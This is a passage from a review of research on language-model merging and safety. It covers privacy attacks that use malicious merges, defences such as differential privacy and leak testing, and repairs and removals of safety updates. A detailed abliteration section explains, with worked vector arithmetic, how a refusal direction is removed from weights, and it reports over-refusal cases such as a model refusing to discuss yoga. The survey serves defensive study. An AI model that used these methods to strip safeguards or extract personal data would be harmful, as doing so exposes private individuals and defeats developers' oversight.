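In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two matched versions of GPT-2 Medium, one trained on 100 particular Enron addresses and a control that had never seen them. The control still got 13 addresses right. The exposed version got 42 right, and further fine-tuning without any real private records raised this to 63. Applying the same fine-tuning update to the control left it at 13. Prior exposure made a large difference, but counting every correct address as a leak would have included some guesses.

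This also affects how to read the rise from 0% to 76% in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*. The 0% came from a model that refused to answer and so made no guesses. A fairer baseline would be a merge of the malicious model with one that was never trained on the addresses. Guessing can't explain the LeakPII results, but it could account for some of the Enron ones.

### Membership inference

Guo and colleagues report membership inference as AUC, which is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50%. With the attacker's instruction, AUC averaged about 50% before merging and 67% afterwards. The gains were much larger for Llama and Gemma than for Qwen.

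LiRA, an established attack that uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text, scored 74% to 78% before merging, and its score changed by less than 1.5 points afterward. So the victim model's weights already contained evidence of which texts it was trained on. Merging exposed some of that evidence to an attacker who could see only the model's written answers.

An attacker can confidently identify many individuals only if the attack makes very few false accusations, and an AUC of 67% doesn't show that it does. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) allowed only one false accusation per 1,000 texts from outside the training data. Their attack identified 14.0% of the training texts, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. The attack needs the model's probabilities, which a chat website may not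 reveal, but anyone can compute them for an open-weight model.

### How realistic the attacks are

Lu and colleagues tested their attack on models that made it unusually easy. They trained each one for eight passes over personal details written as answers to direct questions, the same form in which the attacker later asked for them. A real address is more likely to appear a few times in the middle of long documents. The experiment shows that a merge can expose details that a model has memorised well, but it didn't measure how often companies' models memorise details that well.

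The victims in PhiMM are closer to ordinary practice, because they trained on running text such as emails and court judgments. Recovery with the attacker's instruction was also lower, between 4.7% and 32%. But Guo and colleagues' attacker needs the text around the missing detail, whereas Lu and colleagues' attacker can start with just a name. An attacker could have that text if a court judgment was published with the names blacked out and the victim trained on the full version. Guo and colleagues also list as a limitation that the attacker needs similar private data to prepare the phishing model.

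All the models were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may be more vulnerable, since they tend to memorise more, and Guo and colleagues found that their attack improved as model size increased.

The attacker must also get the malicious model into the merge and then gain access to the merged model. Access is easy if the victim runs it as a public chatbot. Finding the right chatbot can be harder, though public hubs often list the models that went into a merge. If the victim's privately trained model is itself open-weight, the attacker can download it and weaken its refusals directly, without a merge. The two attacks therefore mainly threaten people who keep their own model private but merge it with other people's.

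A careful victim might also notice a drop in quality. Lu and colleagues built malicious versions of three specialist models and merged each with an aligned model. The merge with the instruction-following specialist leaked 63% of the email addresses, but it scored only 6.1% on coding, compared with 36.6% for the original specialist. The merge with the coding specialist kept most of its coding ability and leaked 27%. PhiMM hid the attack better, with little loss of either the advertised skill or the ability to extract personal details.

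### Keeping personal data out of the weights

Neither attack paper tests a defence. The most direct one is to remove personal data before training, because a merged model can't reveal data that none of its source models memorised. The control in *Sleeping Secrets* supports this. An update that exposed 21 more addresses in a model that had seen them exposed no more in a model that hadn't. Automated tools can find most email addresses and phone numbers, but they can miss descriptions such as "the only dentist in the village", which can identify someone without a name. Some models also need personal data for their intended tasks.

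Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text, which should reduce memorisation because models memorise repeated text more easily. It has to catch near-copies too, such as an address quoted in a long chain of replies. It would have done little for Lu and colleagues' victim models, which were trained on the same data eight times. Zaman and colleagues found that memorised text shared by models survives averaging. Someone planning a merge would therefore also have to look for copies across the source models' datasets, but usually nobody has access to all of them.

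Unlearning tries to remove memorized data from a model after training. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li and colleagues used an unlearning method that directly trains a model away from particular answers, and then attacked the model with fine-tuning. The attack barely helped. It raised the share of addresses recovered from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning, and the share stayed at 32.0% after stronger unlearning. But the model still gave out many of the addresses without any attack.

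### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. During training, the developer caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. For any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set of possible outcomes, the method guarantees that

chance of the outcome with the example ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

where ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a very small allowance for failure. When ε is 1, including an example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. When ε is 4, the factor is about 55, which is a much weaker promise, although the actual leakage may be far below the limit.

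This guarantee still holds after merging, because no later calculation on a differentially private model can reveal more about an example than the guarantee allows, as long as the calculation doesn't use the private data again. It therefore holds even if an attacker supplies the other model in the merge, and none of the other defences here offers such a guarantee.

Training with differential privacy can make merged models less accurate. In *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-Large separately on eight tasks with ε set to 4. The separate models averaged 80.6 points, while a model made by simply averaging their weights scored 72.6. Ordinary merges lose accuracy too, so privacy can't explain the whole drop. But the researchers found that the privacy noise moved the models further from their shared base and made their loss more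 sensitive to small weight changes. Song and Zheng's bound depends on the same two factors, distance and curvature.

Liu and colleagues changed the private training to keep models closer to the base and less sensitive to small changes. This raised accuracy to 73.9 for plain averaging and from 74.3 to 76.5 for a TIES merge. With stronger protection (ε = 1), their method raised the TIES merge from 64.6 to 68.4, so privacy still reduced accuracy substantially. They measured accuracy on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and did not test resistance to extraction from a chatbot.

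The guarantee protects only one training example, so a person whose address appears in fifty emails gets much weaker protection than a person whose address appears once. Liu and colleagues also assume that each example belongs to only one source model's data. In *Differentially Private Model Merging*, Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026) instead consider models that were all trained on the same data with different levels of privacy. They calculate how to combine these models to meet a chosen privacy requirement without further training.

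### Testing for leaks after the merge

The owner of the private data is well placed to test a merged model because they know the correct answers. A simple test is to ask the model for the details of people in the training data and count the exact matches. This would expose the attack in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, which relies on direct questions. A coordinator who doesn't have the victim's data can still ask about invented people. If the model supplies an address for one of them, it has stopped refusing such requests, even though it hasn't leaked any real data.

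PhiMM is harder to detect because it relies on an instruction that the tester doesn't know. Someone who ran only the standard prefix attack on the Enron model would have seen recovery fall from 17.4% to 10.9% and concluded that the merge had improved privacy. Ordinary requests to fill in the blanks would have shown a rise, but only from 3.5% to 6.8%. Screening the contributed model before the merge has the same weakness, since the tester still has to guess the instruction.

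A tester needs to try several kinds of prompts, including incomplete documents and lists of possible answers, and give the same prompts to a similar model that never saw the data. Without that comparison, the tester can't tell leaks from lucky guesses. A company that can't rule out a hidden instruction is safer merging before it adds any private data, and fine-tuning the merged model on that data only if it can accept the risk that the model already has the phishing skill.

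## Adding and subtracting a safety update

Merging can weaken a model's refusals, but the same arithmetic can also restore them. Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model on harmless data and then finds that it answers harmful requests it used to refuse. Instead of repeating the safety training, they can add a safety update back to the weights, which takes little computing. But anyone who can add such an update can also subtract it, which might remove a model's refusals with just as little computing.

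### Restoring a lost update

In the two-weight example, the base was (2, 1) and the safety-trained model was (2, 3). The safety vector, which is the second minus the first, is (0, 2). Suppose the owner of the safety-trained model fine-tunes it for maths, which changes the weights by (1, −1) and puts the model at (3, 2). The second weight has now lost half of what safety training added. Adding half of the safety vector gives

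(3, 2) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 3)

The second weight is back at its safety-trained value, and the first weight keeps its maths change.

In practice, the owner doesn't know that half is the right amount. Adding the whole vector would give (3, 4), which goes further than the safety training did and might make the model refuse harmless requests. The owner also can't tell from the arithmetic why maths training lowered the second weight. If the drop was a side effect, the repair does no harm, but if the lower value helped with maths, the repair removes some of that skill.

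Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced this repair under the name RESTA. They treat the change made by fine-tuning as a useful task update minus some amount λ of the safety vector. Adding an amount γ of the vector then leaves

remaining safety loss = (λ − γ) × safety vector

Measuring the safety vector is harder than adding it. Developers usually train a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so the difference in weights between a base model and its chat version reflects both kinds of training. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of the chat model until it answered harmful requests, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's to get the safety vector.

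RESTA was tested on five versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, each fine-tuned on one of Chinese instructions, Hindi instructions, English instructions, code or maths. Each model then answered 550 harmful questions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows averages across the five versions. Task scores come from one test for each skill.

| Model | LoRA: harmful (%) | LoRA: task score | Full fine-tuning: harmful (%) | Full fine-tuning: task score |
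|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.2 | 43.7 | 2.2 | 43.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 33.6 | 47.7 | 22.2 | 49.7 |
| Fine-tuned, with safety vector added | 13.2 | 47.0 | 4.7 | 49.7 |

After full fine-tuning, the repair removed most of the damage with almost no loss in task performance. After LoRA fine-tuning, it erased about a fifth of the improvement in task scores, and the model still answered six times as many harmful questions as the original model.

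The broken copy had trained on some of the test questions, which could have made the results look better than they should. But on a separate set of harmful questions, the harmful response rate of the LoRA models also fell, from 18.2% to 5.9%. The repair worked less well in other languages. On a Chinese translation of the 550 questions, it lowered the rate only from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original chat model.

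### Repairs that don't need an unsafe copy

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, simply average the model from before fine-tuning with the model from after it:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

This λ is the fine-tuned model's share of the average. With equal shares, the example gives (2.5, 2.5), which recovers half of the safety loss but also undoes half of the maths change to the first weight. Some values of λ may still preserve a skill while removing most of the damage to refusals.

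Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use. Averaging often brought the harmful response rate back near that of the aligned model while matching or improving on the fine-tuned model's task performance. It also restored most of Llama's ability to follow explicit instructions, which fine-tuning had reduced.

They chose λ by task performance alone, whereas Hammoud and colleagues' safety-aware search also scores refusals. The safety gain therefore can't come from tuning λ to the safety tests. But they fine-tuned only on harmless data and tested only direct requests, so the averaged models might still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

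This average can't help a specialist that never had safety training, because there is no aligned version from before the fine-tuning. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose MergeAlign for this case. It takes the specialist's update and the update of a chat model built on the same base, and adds both to the base at full strength:

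(2, 1) + (1, −1) + (0, 2) = (3, 2)

A plain average of the same two models gave (2.5, 1.5), so MergeAlign keeps twice as much of the change that safety training made to the second weight.

Thakkar and colleagues used a method called MergeAlign to add the update from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to a model specialized in medicine. The merged model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of 3,021 test prompts. When they instead trained the medical model on human preferences, the rate was 18.5% with LoRA and 10.5% with full fine-tuning. MergeAlign also had the best medical score, at 61.3 compared with 59.8 and 58.6 for the two trained models. The comparison slightly favors MergeAlign because it inherits Meta's own alignment work, while the researchers trained with modest computing resources and public data. Changing the preference data alone lowered the rate of unsafe answers with LoRA to 13.9%.

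MergeAlign also made a Qwen2.5 coding model safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a Qwen2.5 maths model both less safe and worse at maths. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to changes in the weights. That could explain why the model got worse at maths, but not why it became less safe.

### Repairing only part of a model

Fine-tuning may damage some layers of a network more than others, so changing all of them to restore safety can reduce skill for no benefit. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) further train a second copy of the chat model on safe answers to harmful requests. They then check each layer of the fine-tuned model and merge only those that have drifted too far with the matching layers of the safer copy.

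To measure drift in a layer, SafeMERGE projects the fine-tuning update onto the directions in which the developer's alignment training changed that layer. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the update and its projection, and counts a low value as drift.

In the two-weight example, the alignment direction is the second weight. The maths update (1, −1) has the projection (0, −1), and the cosine similarity of the two is about 0.71. But the opposite update, (−1, 1), also scores 0.71, even though it raises the second weight. An update of (0, −1), which only undoes safety training, gets a perfect score of 1. The test measures how far an update strays from the alignment directions, but it can't distinguish strengthening the alignment from reversing it. It may still detect accidental damage, but it would be poor at detecting deliberate tampering.

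The table compares SafeMERGE with RESTA on chat models that Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA. Each cell gives the harmful response rate, then task accuracy, both in percent.

| Chat model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 7.5 / 24.9 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, biomedicine | 5.0 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 72.6 | 5.8 / 57.1 | 8.1 / 72.2 |
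| Qwen2 7B, maths | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 18.8 / 60.7 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, biomedicine | 18.2 / 73.6 | 26.0 / 79.6 | 18.5 / 75.8 | 8.5 / 80.3 |

SafeMERGE kept more than 90% of what Llama had gained from fine-tuning, and Qwen improved slightly. RESTA kept less than half of the gain in every case. On the biomedical task, it left Llama only two points above the original chat model, so it restored safety mostly by undoing the fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found that RESTA reduced task performance much less. Djuhera and colleagues tuned RESTA's settings, but they were comparing it with SafeMERGE, their own method.

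Qwen ended up safer than it had been before any fine-tuning, because the second copy used in SafeMERGE adds new safety training. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data is simpler and did as well as SafeMERGE on this measure for Llama's maths version (7.5%), but it left the biomedical version at 12.2%.

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trim the safety vector instead of choosing layers. They argue that a small component of the vector produces refusals, while its other changes harm general ability. To find that component, they record an aligned model's internal activity as it processes harmful requests and identify the few directions that account for most of it. They then add only the part of the safety vector that lies along those directions, which is called low-rank because a few directions describe it.

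Much of a safety update may be unnecessary. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusals of jailbreak prompts from 81% to 92% but lowered its score for following explicit instructions from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the low-rank component of the same update to the original model also raised refusals to 92%, and left the instruction score at 81.9.

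The method also restored refusals in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on medical questions. Its refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 11% to 99%, while BLEU, which measures how closely answers match reference texts, fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. RESTA raised the refusal rate to 91% but cut BLEU to 0.18. These refusal rates can't be compared directly with the harmful response rates above. A model can also easily reach a high refusal rate by refusing too much, as some of Choudhary and colleagues' merged models did.

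### What subtraction does to image models

Subtraction has legitimate uses. Song and Zheng, for example, describe making a model less biased by subtracting a vector that represents a bias. Most of the detailed evidence on what subtraction removes comes from image models.

Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, such as recognising cars or traffic signs, and subtracted each resulting task vector from the original model. In the largest version of CLIP, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on the control, a general photo-recognition test called ImageNet, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but lowered accuracy on the target task by only four points, so the direction of the task vector caused the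 selective loss.

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, October 2026) extended this to models that don't share a base or an architecture. Park and Cho recorded how fine-tuning changed the way one model matched images to labels, then edited another model's last layer to produce the opposite change. Across 240 combinations of models and tasks, accuracy fell by 35.2 points on the target task, and by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet, the two control tests. The edit reproduces an effect on outputs instead of copying weight changes, so this isn't a test of plain subtraction.

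Park and Cho also tested plain subtraction within a single model, but it was less selective than the earlier work suggests. Accuracy on the target task fell from 58.3% to 28.2%. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on ImageNet but by 13.4 points on CIFAR-100. The measured effect on other tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers test, and researchers who used only ImageNet as a control would have missed most of the damage.

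### Subtracting safety from a language model

Subtracting a safety vector from the model it came from achieves nothing new. In the example,

(2, 3) − (0, 2) = (2, 1)

which is the less safe model that someone needed in order to calculate the vector. An attacker who has that model has already removed the refusals. Subtraction would be useful to them only if a vector from one model also removed refusals from others built on the same base.

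The repair methods give some reason to think it might. Bhardwaj and colleagues added the same safety vector to models fine-tuned for quite different tasks, though they used separate vectors for LoRA and full fine-tuning. *EnchTable* (2025) also derives a general-purpose safety vector from a model whose safety it has removed, without using information about the models it will repair. But both methods add the vector to a model that has lost some of its safety, which could work even if subtracting the vector from an intact model would damage other abilities.

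The study of 120 merges by Ma and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, because adding an "uncensored" update to a chat model is the same as subtracting a safety vector. Adding the update at full strength raised the harmful response rates of all three chat models. But each update came from an abliterated version of the same chat model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect transfers to other models. Ilharco and colleagues' language-model experiment dealt with toxic text in GPT-2, an old model without modern safety training.

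Safety training also differs from an image task such as reading traffic signs because its update usually includes training in following instructions. Subtracting the whole update restores the less useful base model. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) tries to separate instruction-following from task-specific knowledge in task vectors, because ordinary methods edit the whole model without distinguishing the two.

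Researchers disagree about whether safety can be separated at all. Zhou and colleagues believe that it occupies a few directions isolated from general ability. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find them.

They took the strongest directions of the update that alignment or safety training had made to each model. They then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for harmful training than for maths. Instead, keeping these directions made both kinds of update more effective than keeping random ones, though the difference was often small. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the harm score was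 3.66 out of 5 with these directions and about 3.55 with random ones.

In another test, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were maths problems. Removing the supposed safety directions from the resulting update reduced harmfulness and maths ability together. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the directions of the updates from safety, harmful and maths training. The safety and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most, and in some cases they overlapped least, whereas they should have overlapped most if harmful training were simply safety training in reverse.

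This weakens the case that adding and subtracting safety are symmetric. It doesn't refute the LSSF results, because Zhou and colleagues find their directions differently, from the model's internal activity on harmful requests. Their component can help repair a model even if it isn't completely separate from the model's general abilities. An attacker doesn't need complete separation either, because a model that has lost some general ability along with its refusals may still be good enough for the attacker's purpose.

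### Text that breaks down after merging

A repaired model can pass tests of safety and skill and still write badly. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, studied merges meant to bring models closer to human preferences. They tested sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the simple merge formula, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES. Some merges produced localised text degeneration (typically repetition or incoherence) even when overall performance appeared to improve.

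The study covered both interpolation, which stays between two models, and extrapolation, which goes past one of them. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) had proposed extrapolation as a way to strengthen alignment with little computation. In the two-weight example, this means moving from the base through the safety-trained model at (2, 3) to somewhere like (2, 4). The model was never evaluated at that point during training, so there is less reason to expect its other abilities to survive. But Qing and colleagues found problems with merging for alignment more generally, so avoiding extrapolation may not be enough.

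Many of the tests in this section would miss such a fault because they look only at short outputs, such as a refusal, a classification label or the final answer to a maths problem. An average over hundreds of answers can also rise even when a few of them go wrong halfway through. Someone who repairs a model should therefore read some of its longer answers as well as check its scores.

### Who applies the repair

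All these repairs require the person who holds the weights to want a safer model. They suit a company that has accidentally weakened its own chatbot's safety, and a platform could apply them before offering a fine-tuned model to customers. *Addition by Subtraction* (November 2026), a defence paper, considers the case where anyone can download the weights, including people who want help with malware or fraudulent emails. Those people can decline the repair or keep using an unrepaired copy.

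People who can get only the repaired model can still undo the repair by training the model further. In the two-weight example, another round of the same maths training would move the repaired model from (3, 3) to (4, 2), again leaving the second weight with only half of what safety training added.

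## Removing refusal by editing weights

Further training can remove a repaired model's refusals, but abliteration can remove them without any training or examples of harmful answers. This method produced the "uncensored" models in the study of 120 merges. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported the finding behind it and put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model below $5, compared with up to $200 for the fine-tuning by Lermen and colleagues.

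### A direction that controls refusal

While a language model processes a request, its layers read from and add to a shared vector, a list of thousands of numbers that forms the model's internal state. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of those numbers. Researchers had already found directions that track a text's sentiment or whether a statement is true.

Arditi and colleagues compared chat models' internal states on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction that controls refusal. They found one in all 13 open-weight models they studied, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction from a model's state as it ran, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma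 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Some prompt attacks seem to act on the same direction. In Qwen 1.8B, a string of text that defeats refusals lowered the model's activity along this direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The test covered only one model and one string.

### Removing a component from a vector

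Suppose a model's state has only two numbers, and the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. A harmful request puts the model in the state (5, 5). To find how far this state extends along r, multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Removing the component along r means subtracting 7 times r:

(5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new state has no component along r, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A model that refuses whenever the component along r exceeds 3 would have refused before but would now answer.

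A harmless request might produce the state (2, −1), which extends only 0.4 along r. The same operation moves it to (1.76, −1.32), a much smaller change. This is one reason the edit can leave ordinary answers almost unchanged.

So far, somebody has to repeat the subtraction every time the model runs. An edit to the weights makes it permanent, because the state is a sum of what the model's parts write into it. Suppose two parts wrote (3, 1) and (2, 4), which add up to (5, 5). Removing the component along r from each part separately gives

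(1.44, −1.08) + (−0.64, 0.48) = (0.8, −0.6)

which is the same result as before. Each part computes what it writes by multiplying its input by its weights, so the subtraction can go into the weights themselves. The model then never writes along r, whatever the request, and every copy of the edited file behaves the same way.

### How well the first edits worked

Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on 159 HarmBench requests and judged the answers with the benchmark's classifier. The table shows harmful response rates with and without each model's default system prompt.

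| Chat model | Original (%) | Edited, with system prompt (%) | Edited, without system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The edited Llama 2 70B still gave very few harmful answers with its system prompt in place. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, though further analysis suggested that its wording doesn't fully explain the difference from Qwen. The last column matters most for an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the weights can leave out the system prompt.

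The edit had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points, and scores on the maths test GSM8K by −0.7 to +1.5. But all five models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

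Part of that loss came from an imprecise choice of direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found directions that removed refusals about as well as the earlier one but reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average.

### A small share of the weights

Four months before the refusal direction paper, Wei, Huang and colleagues published *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They scored each weight in two Llama 2 chat models for its importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to general tasks. They set to zero those that mattered for refusing but not for the general tasks.

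In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original model. Another version of the experiment involved removing whole directions from the weight matrices, and required removing about 2.5% of them. One such edit left accuracy at 58%, but the model didn't refuse 71% of plain harmful requests and 97% of those with an adversarial string attached.

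These results depended on sparing the weights that also served general tasks. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusing, including those also used for general tasks, refusals disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusing a request requires understanding it and writing a reply, so refusal and general tasks must share some weights. The 3% covers only the safety weights that are easily separated from general ability, and the model uses many others when it refuses.

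Wei and colleagues judged answers only by whether they contained refusal phrases, so their figures for the badly damaged models mean little. Their figures for the edits that left accuracy near 58% are more reliable.

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the few weights critical to refusal hardly protected it during later fine-tuning. With no weights frozen, a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. The figure was the same with 48% of all weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. A small set of weights can therefore be necessary for refusal even though freezing them doesn't preserve it. This helps reconcile the study with that of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no separate set of directions that carried only safety.

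### One direction or several

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", by Arditi and colleagues, can mean that removing one direction is enough to stop a model refusing, or that only one such direction exists. Later work mostly supports the first reading and contradicts the second.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for regions in which every direction controls refusal. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) both control refusal, and so does every mixture of the two in positive amounts. These directions fill a quarter of the plane, which is a two-dimensional cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models seemed to support higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their internal states are larger. The internal state of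 Qwen2.5 14B has 5,120 numbers, compared with 1,536 for the 1.5B version.

Many refusal directions could still belong to one mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other, because removing one changes what later layers compute, which can weaken the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stayed unchanged when they removed the others, and found several. Each was weaker than the original refusal direction, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the original. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, at least in that small model.

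Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question lacks information or asks for something the model can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The refusals differed in wording, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing short expressions of confusion.

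Removing directions had less uniform effects. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. But removing a single direction shared by all eleven categories eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals have a common core, plus features specific to each style and subject.

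*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) measured how many directions it takes to control a refusal. For refusals that came from safety training, one direction was enough both to cause and to suppress them, and adding more helped little. Several different directions worked about equally well, as expected from the cones. But even five directions couldn't reliably control refusals in general, which include those of a model told to refuse every request. The experiments used two small models and only 50 requests per test.

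The original finding therefore still largely holds for someone who wants to remove safety refusals. The later work matters more to people defending a model, because if they block the removal of one direction, an attacker may be able to use another just as effectively.

### Whether newer models resist better

The developer of a newer editing method has argued that direction-based edits work easily on older models but often fail on the latest ones. His method instead adjusts the weights until the model's internal response to harmful requests resembles its response to harmless ones.

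*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested the claim in November 2026 on four models and their predecessors. Young applied three direction-based edits and the newer optimisation-based edit to each model, with the same amount of search for good settings and the same limit on how far the model could drift from the original. The table shows the percentage of 972 harmful requests that each model refused, according to an automatic judge. The last column gives the most effective of the four edits.

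| Model | Original | Direction-based edits, average | Optimisation-based edit | Most effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 61.4 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3 | 66.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2 | 21.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1 | 58.3 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7 | 14.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
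| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The newer models did not consistently resist the edits better than their predecessors. Olmo 3.1 kept 37 points more of its refusals than OLMo 2 under the direction-based edits, but slightly fewer under the optimisation-based one. Qwen3.8 resisted the optimisation-based edit far better than its predecessor, while Gemma 4 lost almost all its refusals under that edit. Gemma 4 appeared to resist the direction-based edits better than Gemma 2, but this was entirely due to requests for malicious code, and it did worse than Gemma 2 on the other requests.

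Most of these differences could be due to chance in the search. On a smaller pair of Qwen models, Young ran every search twice, and the second run changed the remaining refusals by a median of 9.4 points. One apparent 14-point gain in resistance disappeared in the second run. He ran the searches on the four larger pairs only once, and only the Olmo result under direction-based edits clearly exceeded this variation. No human checked the judge's labels, and the models answered with their reasoning mode off, although reasoning before an answer can also lead a model to refuse.

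Averages over several edits also overstate the protection, because an attacker can try them all and keep the most effective one. No newer model refused more than 14% of the requests after its most effective edit, and further effort lowers that figure. Young tested edited copies that other people had published. One copy of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4% of the requests, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%. Counting those copies, each of the four newer models had a version that refused 4% or less.

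The loss of ability was usually small. Across the edited models in the main comparison, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Individual scores sometimes fell further. An edited OLMo 2, for example, dropped 13 points on one coding test. Young also modified one direction-based edit to suit the design of the Gemma and OLMo models. This change reduced Gemma 4's remaining refusals from about 40% to 20% but lowered its average score by 21 points. The optimisation-based edit removed nearly all of Gemma 4's refusals and lowered its average score by no more than 4.2 points, so the refusals can be removed without severe damage.

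### Willingness and ability

Removing a component from a vector only discards information. In the two-number example, the result (0.8, −0.6) contains no information that wasn't already in the original state (5, 5). This kind of edit can give users access to knowledge the model already has, but it can't teach the model how to make something it never learned about.

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, showed the difference with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models. They wanted examples for training software that detects security flaws, so they asked the models to add a known type of flaw to safe programs. The 14-billion-parameter model refused every time. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 73% of requests based on one collection of programs and 5% of those based on another, and the 3-billion-parameter model almost never refused.

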